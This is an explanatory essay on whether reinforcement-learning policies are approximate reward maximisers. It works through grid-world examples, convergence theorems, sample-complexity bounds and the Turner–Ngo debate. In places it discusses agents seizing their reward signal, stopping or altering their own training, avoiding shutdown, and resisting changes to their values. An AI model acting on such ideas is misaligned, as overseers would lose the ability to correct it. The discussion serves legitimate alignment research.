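# Whether trained policies can be understood as approximate reward maximisers in large state spaces

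## Reward, policies and states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, called the reward, and changes so that high rewards become more frequent. Developers have used it to train programs that play Go and chess, to control robots and, more recently, to shape how language models answer questions and carry out tasks. It differs from supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that after each action the agent is told the immediate reward and the next state, but not which action would have been best in the long run. It has to find that out by trying different actions.

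People often describe the system that this training produces as maximising reward, at least approximately. This matters for predicting what the system will do in untested situations. Whether the description is true depends on what "approximately" means and on how many of the possible situations the training covered.

### A world of five cells

In a simple example, a delivery robot carries a parcel along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right on each step. The parcel belongs at the depot in cell 5, but a shelf in cell 1 is a poor but acceptable substitute. The designers give the robot 10 points for entering cell 5, 2 points for entering cell 1, and nothing for any other step. The episode ends when the robot enters either end cell. Researchers call toy problems of this kind grid worlds.

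The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Here it is the number of the robot's cell, since how the robot got there makes no difference. The *actions* are left and right. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always move right" or "toss a coin". The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually with later reward counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks right from cell 2 collects its 10 points on the third step, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. If it turns left instead, it collects 2 points on the first step, so its return is 2.

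The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Under "always move right", cell 4 has the value 10, because the next step gives a reward of 10. Cell 3 has the value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and cell 2 has 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each value is the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. This rule is the Bellman equation. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives its general form, which averages over the possible next states when chance affects which one follows.

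An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. To find it here, one can compare the two actions in every cell, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards:

| Cell | Return after moving left | Return after moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 |

Moving right gives the higher return in every cell, so "always move right" is optimal, but only for this way of counting future reward. With γ = 0.4, walking from cell 2 to the depot is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6, less than the 2 points on the left, so the best move in cell 2 becomes left. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point with a small diagram in which three ways of counting future reward each favour a different first move. Calling a policy a reward maximiser is therefore incomplete without specifying which return it maximises.

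With only three cells to decide about, a computer can find the optimum by going through all of them. An algorithm called value iteration starts with every value at zero and repeatedly recalculates them all from the Bellman equation. The first sweep gets cell 4 right, the second corrects cell 3 to 9, and the third corrects cell 2 to 8.1, after which nothing changes. Plaat notes that value iteration provably converges to the optimal values, but does so by enumerating essentially the whole state space.

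### How training changes a policy

Value iteration also needs to know the rules of the world in advance. Policy-gradient methods do without them. They run the current policy, look at the returns that came back, and adjust. The simplest is REINFORCE. The policy contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For every action a that the agent took in a state s, with return G from that point on, the method changes the parameters like this:

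θ ← θ + α · G · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The term with ∇ is the direction in which moving the parameters raises this probability, and α is a small step size. The update makes each sampled action more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it.

Suppose the robot's policy has a single parameter θ and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). Let θ = 0, which makes this probability 50 per cent, and let α = 0.1. If the robot goes right from cell 2 and carries on to the depot, the return is 8.1, and the update for that first move raises the probability of moving right to about 60 per cent. If it goes left, the return is 2, and the update lowers the probability of moving right to 47.5 per cent. Each action therefore becomes more likely when the robot samples it, and right gains overall only because its update is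 larger. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from G, such as the average return from that state, here 5.05. The result is 3.05 for going right and −3.05 for going left, and either update raises the probability of moving right to about 54 per cent.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a later method that is common in training language models, keeps this logic. A second network estimates the baseline, an arrangement Plaat calls actor-critic. PPO also stops pushing a sampled action's probability further in the same direction once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20 per cent, from its value when the agent gathered the data. In both methods, reward acts as a multiplier on the update. The policy takes in the state and outputs action probabilities, and it doesn't receive reward as an input unless the designers include it.

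The robot could instead have kept a table with a separate number for each cell. An update in cell 2 would then have left cells 3 and 4 unchanged. With the single shared parameter, one lucky walk from cell 2 makes the robot more likely to move right everywhere, including in cells it has never entered. This is a simple case of function approximation, in which a model with far fewer parameters than there are states represents the policy, so that learning in one state changes behaviour in others. A neural network does this with millions or billions of parameters and can distinguish between states much more finely. Plaat gives two reasons for preferring a network to a table. There are too many states to store, and the states met in training are a small share of the possible ones, so the policy has to do something sensible in states that are new to it. The network will always do something in a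 new state, because it gives out probabilities for any input, but this doesn't guarantee that what it does is sensible.

### How large is large

Go shows how large a state space can be. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and a connected group of stones comes off the board when it has no empty point next to it. A position is therefore legal if every group has at least one such empty point. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2 × 10^170, or roughly 1.2 per cent of all the ways to fill the board with black, white and empty points. Enumerating only the moves just ahead does not help much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates that roughly 250 moves are available per turn, which makes about 10^24 sequences of ten moves.

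DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it played 29 million games in its longer training run of 40 days. The paper does not give the number of positions, but it can be estimated from the length of a game. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that a game on the full board often exceeds 250 moves. At 250 moves a game, the run covered about 7 × 10^9 positions, fewer if repeats are left out. The limit of 722 moves a game caps the figure at about 2 × 10^10. The program also ran 1,600 simulations per move, each evaluating at most one new position, and including these brings the total to around 10^13. Training therefore visited about one legal position in 3 × 10^160, or one in 2 × 10^157 with the simulations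 included, which is a negligible fraction either way.

For a language model, the state is at least the text so far. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If we assume round figures of 100,000 tokens for both the vocabulary and the context (the longest text the model can take in), there are 100,000^100,000, or 10^500,000, possible full contexts. There are more possible texts of just 35 tokens, about the length of a longish sentence, than legal positions in Go. A training run that generated a trillion tokens would pass through at most 10^12 different texts.

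All these figures depend on what one counts as the state. In Go, the state strictly includes more than the stones on the board, because the rules forbid certain repetitions and the legal moves therefore depend on earlier positions. For this reason, AlphaGo Zero's network received the last eight board positions and the colour to play (Silver et al.). Counting complete histories gives much larger numbers, even on a tiny board. Tromp and Farnebäck count 57 legal positions on a board of 2 by 2 points, but 386,356,909,593 possible games. For a language model that can use tools, the state also includes the files, web pages and programs that its actions can affect, which nobody could count.

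One can also count states more coarsely. Treating rotations and reflections of a Go board as the same position divides the number of positions by about eight. Much larger reductions must be possible, since most of the 10^170 positions would never arise in a sensible game, most of the 10^500,000 texts are gibberish, and two prompts that differ by a comma usually call for the same answer. The raw number of states makes a table infeasible, but it doesn't measure how many *different* things a policy has to get right, and there is no agreed way to count those for language.

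### The claim and the rebuttal

The claim that trained policies approximately maximise reward is based on how training updates work. Each update makes actions that were followed by higher returns more likely, and training repeats this a very large number of times. Textbooks also define the problem in terms of maximising reward. In their survey, Kaelbling and colleagues describe the agent's job as finding a policy that "maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement". The argument is that a capable network with enough training should come close to the optimum, and that this is good enough. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent that soon levels off at 99 per cent of optimal may well be preferable to one that is sure to reach the optimum eventually but learns slowly at first. If the claim holds, we can predict what a trained system will do by working out what would earn it the most reward.

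The rebuttal is that repeated updates need not produce an optimal policy. Defining an agent's job is not evidence that any agent does it. The classic proofs that a learning algorithm reaches an optimal policy require it to try every action in every state repeatedly. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the theory behind these proofs also assumes a state space that one can enumerate and store in memory. No training run on Go or language comes close to meeting these conditions. The proofs therefore do not cover the systems people care about, and anyone who expects those systems to maximise reward needs another reason.

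The rebuttal removes the guarantee that trained policies maximise reward, but does not by itself show that they fall short. AlphaGo Zero visited only one in every 3 × 10^160 positions during training, yet it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a related program that had beaten top professionals 60 to 0. This shows that it played very well in positions it had mostly never seen, but not how close it was to optimal, because nobody knows how a perfect player would fare against it.

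### Four meanings of "approximate reward maximiser"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one phrase for different properties. At least four are in play:

1. The policy earns nearly the maximal return on the training distribution, that is, in the situations that occur during training, weighted by how often they occur.
2. It also earns a high return in situations that did not occur in training.
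3. When reward and the task come apart, so that the agent can have the reward without doing the task or do the task without the reward, it chooses the reward.
4. It computes its actions from an internal representation of reward: something inside the network stands for reward, and the network selects actions by how much of it they are likely to bring.

The delivery robot can have the first property and lack all the others. Suppose training has raised its single parameter θ so high that it almost always moves right. In the training building, where the depot is in cell 5, its return is almost exactly 8.1, the maximum.

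Suppose the robot is now in a building with the depot in cell 1 and the shelf in cell 5. The robot never visited these states in training, because the depot's location is part of the state. It starts in cell 2, one step from the depot and its 10 points, but walks the other way and ends with a discounted return of 1.62. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

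Suppose the robot is then returned to the old building, where an engineer has left a test button on the floor of cell 1. The button credits 20 points to any robot that rolls over it and ends the episode with the parcel undelivered. Turning left would now earn 20, but the robot goes right, delivers the parcel and earns 8.1. Someone who took it for a reward maximiser would have predicted that it would turn left. Its designers would probably prefer that it deliver the parcel, as it did.

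The policy consists of a single number that makes the action "right" likely. Reward shaped that number during training, but the finished policy has no room for an internal representation of reward, and nothing in it predicts reward.

A network with billions of parameters has room for much more, and for such a network the question is empirical. The properties also need different evidence. Returns recorded during training are evidence of how well a system performs in familiar situations, but its performance in unfamiliar ones has to be tested separately. Learning whether it prefers reward to the task requires constructing cases where the two conflict, and learning what it computes requires examining its internals.

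The properties sometimes constrain one another. If test buttons had been present in a tenth of the training episodes, a policy that ignored them would have lost 11.9 points in each of those episodes, so near-maximal return in training would have required choosing the reward over the task. If a button appeared in one episode in a million, ignoring it would lower the average return by about 0.00001 points, and no one looking at the training returns would notice. A policy can also prefer reward without representing it internally. For example, a robot that had often met the buttons in training could simply acquire a habit of rolling over them. Conversely, a system could select every action by its expected reward and still earn little because its expectations were wrong.

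## The argument from states never visited

The rebuttal targets convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to reach an optimal policy. The best known is about Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992) gave a detailed proof in *Q-Learning*.

### What the theorem requires

Q-learning keeps a table with one number for every pair of a state x and an action a. The number, Q(x, a), estimates the return from taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterwards. Whenever the agent takes a in x, receives reward r and lands in state y, it changes that one entry:

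Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q(y, b)]

The term in square brackets is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action b, according to the current table. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards it. The delivery robot's table has six entries, one for each combination of three cells and two actions. If they all start at zero and α is 0.5, the first move from cell 4 into the depot raises the entry for that move to 5, and the second raises it to 7.5. The next move right from cell 3 raises its entry to 0.5 × 0.9 × 7.5, or about 3.4. Over many trips, the value of the depot spreads back to the entries for cells farther from it.

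Watkins and Dayan proved that when the values are stored in a look-up table, every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1 if the world has finitely many states and actions, fixed rules and bounded rewards, and if the step sizes meet two requirements. For each pair of state and action, the step sizes must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number, as with the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first requirement lets an estimate move any distance from a wrong starting value, and the second makes the steps shrink fast enough for chance fluctuations to average out. Since no step size exceeds 1, the first requirement also means that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely many times.

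The proof shows where this last condition comes from. It treats the agent's experience as a deck of cards, one for each step, with the initial guesses on the bottom card. To play action a in state x, one goes down the deck through the cards that record a in x, tosses a weighted coin at each, and replays the first card whose coin lands heads. The Q-table is exactly right for this card game. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real world, so the table becomes right for that as well. But if the agent never tried an action in some state, the deck has no cards for it, and the game uses the initial guess instead.

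Suppose the robot instead always takes the action with the higher entry, and its first move from cell 2 happens to be left. It earns 2 points, and the entry for left rises to 1 while the entry for right stays at 0. The robot therefore turns left in every later episode and gets a return of 2, although 8.1 was available.

Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that trying every action in every state infinitely many times may seem a strong condition, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. They also note that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the values are not stored in a look-up table. Modern systems use neural networks instead, so they do not meet this condition either, and the theorem does not apply to them.

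### The number of samples

The theorem sets no deadline. A later line of work asks how many samples a learner needs for a policy within ε of optimal, where a sample is one trial of an action in a state. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved the first upper and lower bounds that match, for learning the optimal values. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding result for policies. With |S| states, |A| actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the number of samples is of the order of

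|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

leaving out logarithmic factors. This holds even for a learner that knows the rewards in advance and can put itself in any state at will, so it has no exploring to do.

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. For a policy within 1 point of optimal, the formula then gives a million samples for each pair of state and action. The robot's six pairs need about six million samples, which is excessive for a corridor of five cells but feasible. A problem the size of Go, with 2 × 10^170 states and 250 actions, needs 5 × 10^178 samples, whereas AlphaGo Zero evaluated at most about 10^13 positions. For texts of 35 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula gives 10^186 samples.

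Accepting a rougher approximation hardly helps. Chen and colleagues show that the learner needs about 1/(1 − γ) samples per pair before any guarantee can improve on a random guess. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 samples per pair, or 5 × 10^174 in total for the problem the size of Go. At this scale, the theorems therefore don't guarantee that training gets close to the optimum, or even that it does better than a random guess.

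### Turner's use of the argument

The best-known statement of the rebuttal is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner. He argues against expecting trained agents to be "reward optimizers", meaning agents that earn a lot of reward and also fit the third of the four readings, choosing reward over the task. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

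Turner asks what would follow if the convergence theorems did describe real learners. His example is value iteration, in which each sweep passes the value of a rewarding state one step further back. Suppose that a drug would be extremely rewarding but is only available on the other side of the world. After enough sweeps, the value of your current state reflects the drug's reward, and the optimal policy is to travel to get it. In this sense, a learning algorithm with a convergence guarantee could force you to become an addict.

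People's learning does not force them to do this because, Turner argues, they never meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. An AI that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself", so practical agents will not explore in that way. They also need not try taking control of their own reward signal (wireheading). He concludes that the theorems "don't apply even a little—even in spirit".

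The example conflates two theorems that fail to apply for different reasons. Value iteration is infeasible because it requires knowing the rules of the world in advance and sweeping over every state, but it doesn't require trying any actions. A traveller who knew those rules would know the drug's value before taking it. Turner's remark about exploration addresses the Q-learning theorem, because Q-learning has to try every action, but it alone gives no reassurance about an agent that could predict the reward from a good model of the world.

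### Agents that cannot try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a formal counterpart to the remark that a thorough explorer would kill itself. They consider agents that are guaranteed to do well in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, in the sense that their expected future reward approaches the best still possible from wherever they have ended up. With probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent has lost every recurring opportunity to cause its own destruction, which for an agent in the real world would be a great loss of ability.

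The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward permanently. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after a finite number of attempts. Another possible environment would have behaved identically so far, but in it the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart, and its guarantee covers both, so it must keep making the attempt. It therefore keeps trying everything it has recurring opportunities to try. If one of those things destroys it with a probability of at least, say, 1 per cent each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

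The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap where it can gain nothing therefore counts as optimal. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about safe exploration.

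This result assumes that the agent can't restart, but most training allows restarts. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games and start again after each one. A developer can let a language model delete every file in a simulated computer and then restore the files from a copy. Destructive actions don't prevent systems trained this way from exploring, so the rebuttal has to rest on the number of states. Danger matters for an agent that learns while acting in the world, where some actions can't be undone.

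Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, also makes the point about irreversible actions, and adds that he expects advanced agents to operate in environments that keep changing and offer far too many possible actions to explore. Change undermines the theorem even in the corridor, because the shrinking step sizes that secure convergence in a fixed world make the robot slow to adjust. Suppose that the robot has entered the depot from cell 4 a thousand times, with step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and someone then swaps the depot and the shelf in a way that it cannot detect. Moving right from cell 4 now earns 2 instead of 10, but the table entry is close to the average of everything seen so far, so it takes about another thousand trials to fall halfway to 2. A constant step size would follow the change much faster, but it violates the theorem's condition on the squares of the step sizes.

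Turner has also questioned whether "training until convergence" describes anything definite. In replies to critics, he distinguished the claim that nobody will run training for long enough from the stronger claim that the limit often makes no sense for a real-world agent. Infinite data could contain different kinds of experience in any proportion, and someone has to specify the proportions. The result may also depend on whether the amount of data or the training time goes to infinity first. A physical agent also has only finite time, because the sun will burn out.

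Turner also points out that an agent might alter or stop its own training. If it set its learning rate to zero, the sum of its step sizes would be finite, but the convergence proof requires that sum to be infinite. Bounds for finite training times would fail too, because they assume that the algorithm keeps running as specified. This objection applies to fewer agents than the others, because it requires an agent that can change its training process and has some reason to do so. The delivery robot and a Go program cannot change theirs. The objection matters most for the very capable future agents that Turner has in mind, and a proof that assumes undisturbed training does not cover them.

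The simplest version of his argument is about language models. A model in training will not try every sequence of tokens that fits in its context even once, let alone infinitely often.

### The earlier dispute over optimal policies

Turner once took the other side of a closely related argument. He had proved theorems about optimal policies in small, fully observable worlds. They indicate that for most reward functions, the optimal policy tends to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, objected in an online exchange that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided.

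Ngo objected that optimal policies differ in kind from the policies that training produces. He gave the example of humans whose neurons were arranged in the best possible way for reproductive success. They would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we can learn nothing from this about how people behave. He argued that an optimal policy in a realistic environment would be impossibly complex and would need infinite computation. He described an optimal tabular policy as "a cheat sheet" rather than skill at a task, though it happens to look like skill in very simple cases.

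Turner replied that the optimum was a simplified version of the real problem, like a physicist's spherical cow. One first works out the simple case and then asks which differences from reality matter. He argued that anyone who thinks a system would be dangerous at the optimum but safe after realistic training should explain why. Ngo answered that some simplifications mislead, and compared Turner's model to a spherical cow of infinite mass, which would swallow the hill instead of rolling down it.

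Turner's best point in the exchange was that we can rule out some behaviour without being able to predict exactly what an agent will do. He could not predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if even we can see that a policy is worse than some alternative, a much more capable agent will see it too. Ngo replied that this argument makes assumptions about the agent's goals. Training on a reward function produces some set of learned goals, and the goals networks tend to learn may be distributed very differently from the reward functions a theorist writes down.

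Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been very right and that ignoring the point had made his own work much less impactful. He still thinks his theorems reveal something interesting about agents that plan with an internal utility function (a measure of how good each outcome is), but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

Ngo's distinction bears on the rebuttal, although a change of mind doesn't show who was right. The Kasparov argument requires a player who is competent and trying to win. The player needn't be perfect, because even one who is far from perfect will avoid mate in two. Optimality theorems would have established both competence and the aim of winning, by showing that training produces a policy that gets the most reward in every state. Without them, strong performance is evidence that a policy is competent, but it leaves open what the policy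 pursues in states where reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it.

### What losing the guarantee implies

A policy can be close to optimal without the theorems' guarantee, because a learner only has to succeed in its own world, while the theorems' conditions are needed to guarantee success in every possible world.

Suppose the robot with a single parameter now has a corridor of a million cells, later reward counts in full (γ = 1), and every training episode starts within ten cells of the depot. Training raises the probability of moving right until it is almost 1. Moving right is optimal in all million cells, although the robot has visited only a small stretch at one end. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this policy, because the policy isn't a table and most of the states went unvisited. If the designers had put 20 points at the far end instead of 2, the same training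 would have produced the same policy, and it would have been wrong in every cell. The outcome depends on whether the unvisited part of the world resembles the visited part in the way the policy requires.

Chen and colleagues prove their lower bound on samples using worlds built to be hard, and they count a policy as successful only if it is within ε of optimal from *every* state. The bound therefore doesn't show that every learner with too few samples ends up with a poor policy. In these worlds, the agent stays in a state and receives a reward of 1 per step until it drops into a dead end with no reward. One action makes this drop slightly less likely than the others do. It is the same action in every state except possibly one, and the learner has to find the exception even though nothing that happens in one state gives any information about another.

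With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, as above, the better action in the construction is worth about 77 points and the others about 75. A policy that takes the usual action everywhere earns about 77 points from every state except one, where it loses about 2. In a world with as many states as Go, its loss averaged over all states is about 10^−170 points, but it still counts as a failure under the theorem.

There are also environments in which a learner that has visited few of the states does much worse than optimal on average. If the best action in each state were drawn at random, independently of the others, a learner that had visited a negligible fraction of the states could only guess in the rest. Go and language clearly have more structure than this, and for structured problems learning theory has bounds that do not depend on the number of states.

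The four readings of "approximate reward maximiser" fare differently under the argument.

Of the readings of "approximate reward maximiser", near-maximal return on the training distribution is the least vulnerable to the argument from unvisited states, because states that never occur in training carry no weight in that distribution. In a very large state space, most long texts or late Go positions are new to the policy when it meets them in training, so if its returns are high, it is handling states it had not seen before. A policy can still fall short on this reading if it never tries a better action in a familiar state. The robot that always turned left had visited cell 2 in every episode and still earned 2 instead of 8.1.

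The argument most weakens the second reading, that the policy will earn a high return in situations that did not occur in training. Only the theorems could have guaranteed this, and they do not apply here. Any confidence has to come from tests, or from knowing how the new situations relate to those in training.

On the third reading, Turner is right that no theorem compels a trained policy to choose reward over the task, but it doesn't follow that the policy will choose the task. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this objection in the discussion of Turner's essay. He doubted that incomplete exploration would teach an agent to value completing the task instead of reward, unless the two coincided perfectly in practice. If they differ in situations that training covers, the updates favour reward there. Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion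 go together in the first examples, an agent may come to value either or both. An agent that values the task, and understands its situation well enough, may then avoid experiences that would change what it values. Ngo agreed that agents could acquire other goals before convergence. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, found Byrnes's story plausible where reward and task completion diverge only in rare cases, such as seizing control of the reward, but less so where small differences are constant. For instance, an agent trained on human ratings might almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

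The number of unvisited states doesn't settle this dispute, which is about which experiences training contains and what a network learns from them. A reluctance to explore doesn't show that an agent is indifferent to reward, either. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that maximises expected reward by design and still stops exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing at first and may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time, with an even chance that it never will. The discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected reward, averaged over time with discounting, from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103, and another attempt would lower the average to 0.46 or less. A reward maximiser therefore never tries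 it again.

The convergence theorems cannot establish the fourth reading, that the policy computes its actions from an internal representation of reward, because they concern only which actions the policy takes, not how it computes them. An agent that acts by looking up the highest entry in a Q-table, which is an explicit record of expected future reward, fits this reading from its first step, before anything has converged. The robot stuck at the shelf also fits it while earning a quarter of the possible return, whereas the single-parameter robot earns almost all of the possible return without representing reward anywhere.

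## What learning theory guarantees in large state spaces

Bounds that grow with the number of states usually require a policy to be near-optimal from every state. In training, developers measure the average return over episodes that start in certain situations and then follow the policy. An exact formula relates this average to the quality of the policy's individual decisions, and the formula does not include the number of states.

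### Adding up the cost of mistakes

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π from the start of an episode, and let π* be an optimal policy. V*(s) is the value of state s under π*, and Q*(s, a) is the correct entry for state s and action a in a Q-learning table. V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the expected return lost by choosing a in s, which is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

Now follow π through an episode with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. The best available return at the start can be written as a sum in which everything else cancels:

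V*(s₀) = Σ γ^t · [V*(sₜ) − γ · V*(sₜ₊₁)]

Subtract the discounted rewards that π collected from both sides. The left side becomes the shortfall of π against the optimum. On the right, each bracket becomes V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + γ · V*(sₜ₊₁)], and the part after the minus sign equals Q*(sₜ, aₜ) on average over chance. The shortfall is therefore the discounted sum of the costs of the actions that π took. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the sum can also be written as a multiple of an average:

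J(π*) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] over the states that π visits and the actions it takes there

The average in the performance difference lemma gives earlier steps more weight, in line with the discounting. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) state the lemma for any two policies in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* and credit it to Kakade and Langford.

We can check this with the delivery robot. Suppose it tosses a coin at every step and happens to go from cell 2 to cell 3, back to cell 2, and then left to the shelf. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, which is 6.48 less than the optimal 8.1. The first move lost nothing. The move left from cell 3 lost 9 − 7.29 = 1.71, or 1.54 after discounting. The last move lost 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, or 4.94 after discounting. The discounted losses add up to 6.48.

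With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the multiplier 1/(1 − γ) is 100. A policy that loses an average of 0.01 points per action therefore loses 1 point in total out of a possible 100, whether the world has ten states or 10^170. States that the policy never reaches add no separate term to this loss, however badly the policy would act in them.

States that a policy never reaches can still matter a great deal through the states it does reach. Suppose an episode starts in front of two doors. With the best play afterwards, going left gives a reward of 0.5 on every step, for a return of 50, and going right gives a reward of 1 on every step, for a return of 100. A policy that always goes left and then plays perfectly makes a mistake only on the first step. That step has 1 per cent of the weight and its action loses 50 points, so the lemma gives a shortfall of 100 × 0.01 × 50 = 50,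 which is half the available return. The policy's own experience doesn't reveal this loss, because V* at the doors depends on rooms that it has never entered.

The lemma also holds with the two policies swapped. The shortfall is then an average, over the states that an *optimal* policy visits, of how much the optimal action would gain if π took over again afterwards. Suppose π would earn nothing behind the right door. Going right once and then following π earns 1 point, which is 49 less than going left. Behind the door, each optimal action gains 1 point over what π would do, and those steps have a total discounted weight of 99. The sum is −49 + 99 = 50, as before. A learner that improves π in small steps, using only episodes that start at the doors, therefore has good evidence for going left, although all the possible gain is behind the right door.

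### Paying for the horizon or for the policy class

Some methods do not depend on the number of states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume a simulator that can start from any given state. To choose a move, their algorithm tries each action in the simulator C times and records the resulting states. It repeats this from each of those states, to a depth of H steps. It then works back up, averaging over the C samples and taking the best action at each level. C depends on the accuracy required but not on the number of states, much as a poll's margin of error depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

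The method makes about (|A| · C)^H calls to the simulator, where |A| is the number of actions. With γ = 0.99, ignoring everything after H steps keeps the error below 1 point only if H is at least 459. Even with two actions and one sample of each, that makes about 10^138 calls for a single move. No method can avoid this exponential growth in every world. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any learning algorithm, some deterministic world with A actions and T steps per episode requires about T · A^T / 2 steps of experience. In such a world, exactly one sequence of actions leads to a reward, and the learner may have to try half of all sequences before finding it.

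Another way to avoid counting states is to limit the policies under consideration. Ng and Jordan (2000) do this in *PEGASUS*, which relies on a simulator that one can replay. All chance in a simulator comes from random numbers, so one can draw m starting states with a list of random numbers for each, and test every policy on the same m scenarios. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given policy's average over m scenarios differs from its true expected return by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With N policies, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

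m = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

For a class of 2^1,000,000 policies and an error of 0.1, ln N is about 693,000 and m is about 3.5 × 10^7 episodes. m does not depend on the number of states and barely depends on the certainty required. Lowering δ from 5 per cent to one in a billion adds fewer than 900 episodes. With m episodes, the policy with the best score is within 0.2 of the best policy in the class, since each policy's score may be off by up to 0.1.

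The million in this calculation is the number of bits needed to specify a policy. By the same formula, a network with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 5.5 × 10^11 episodes, 19,000 times the number of games AlphaGo Zero played. The formula covers only the number of scenarios, not the computation needed to search for the best policy. Nobody can test 2^1,000,000 policies one by one, and gradient training may stop at a policy far from the best in the class.

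Where the formula applies, it covers whichever policy the search stops at. High training returns are therefore good evidence that the policy is an "approximate reward maximiser" in the first sense, that it gets a high return in familiar situations, but they can't show how much higher the return could have been. The guarantee holds only for new episodes drawn in the same way as the training episodes, so it doesn't cover a building where the depot and the shelf have swapped places.

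### Policy gradients and coverage

Agarwal and colleagues analysed the kind of method that developers use to train networks. They focus mainly on the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the action probabilities. They note that it is closely related to TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), the predecessor of PPO. If the policy is a table and the learner knows the exact gradients, the method finds a policy within ε of optimal after at most 2/((1 − γ)² · ε) updates, whatever the number of states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 20,000 updates. However, assuming exact gradients leaves out much of the difficulty, because computing them requires the value of every action in every state that matters.

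The more realistic result is for a restricted class of policies and for gradients estimated from samples. With two actions, and leaving out constants, the best policy found during T updates falls short of the optimum by at most

√[(κ · ε_stat + D · ε_approx) / (1 − γ)³] + 1/((1 − γ) · √T)

The last term shrinks as training goes on. The estimation error ε_stat comes from limited data and shrinks as the learner gathers more. The approximation error ε_approx would remain even with unlimited data, because no setting of the parameters reproduces the action values exactly. Both are squared errors averaged over situations that occur in training, and ordinary supervised learning can keep such errors small.

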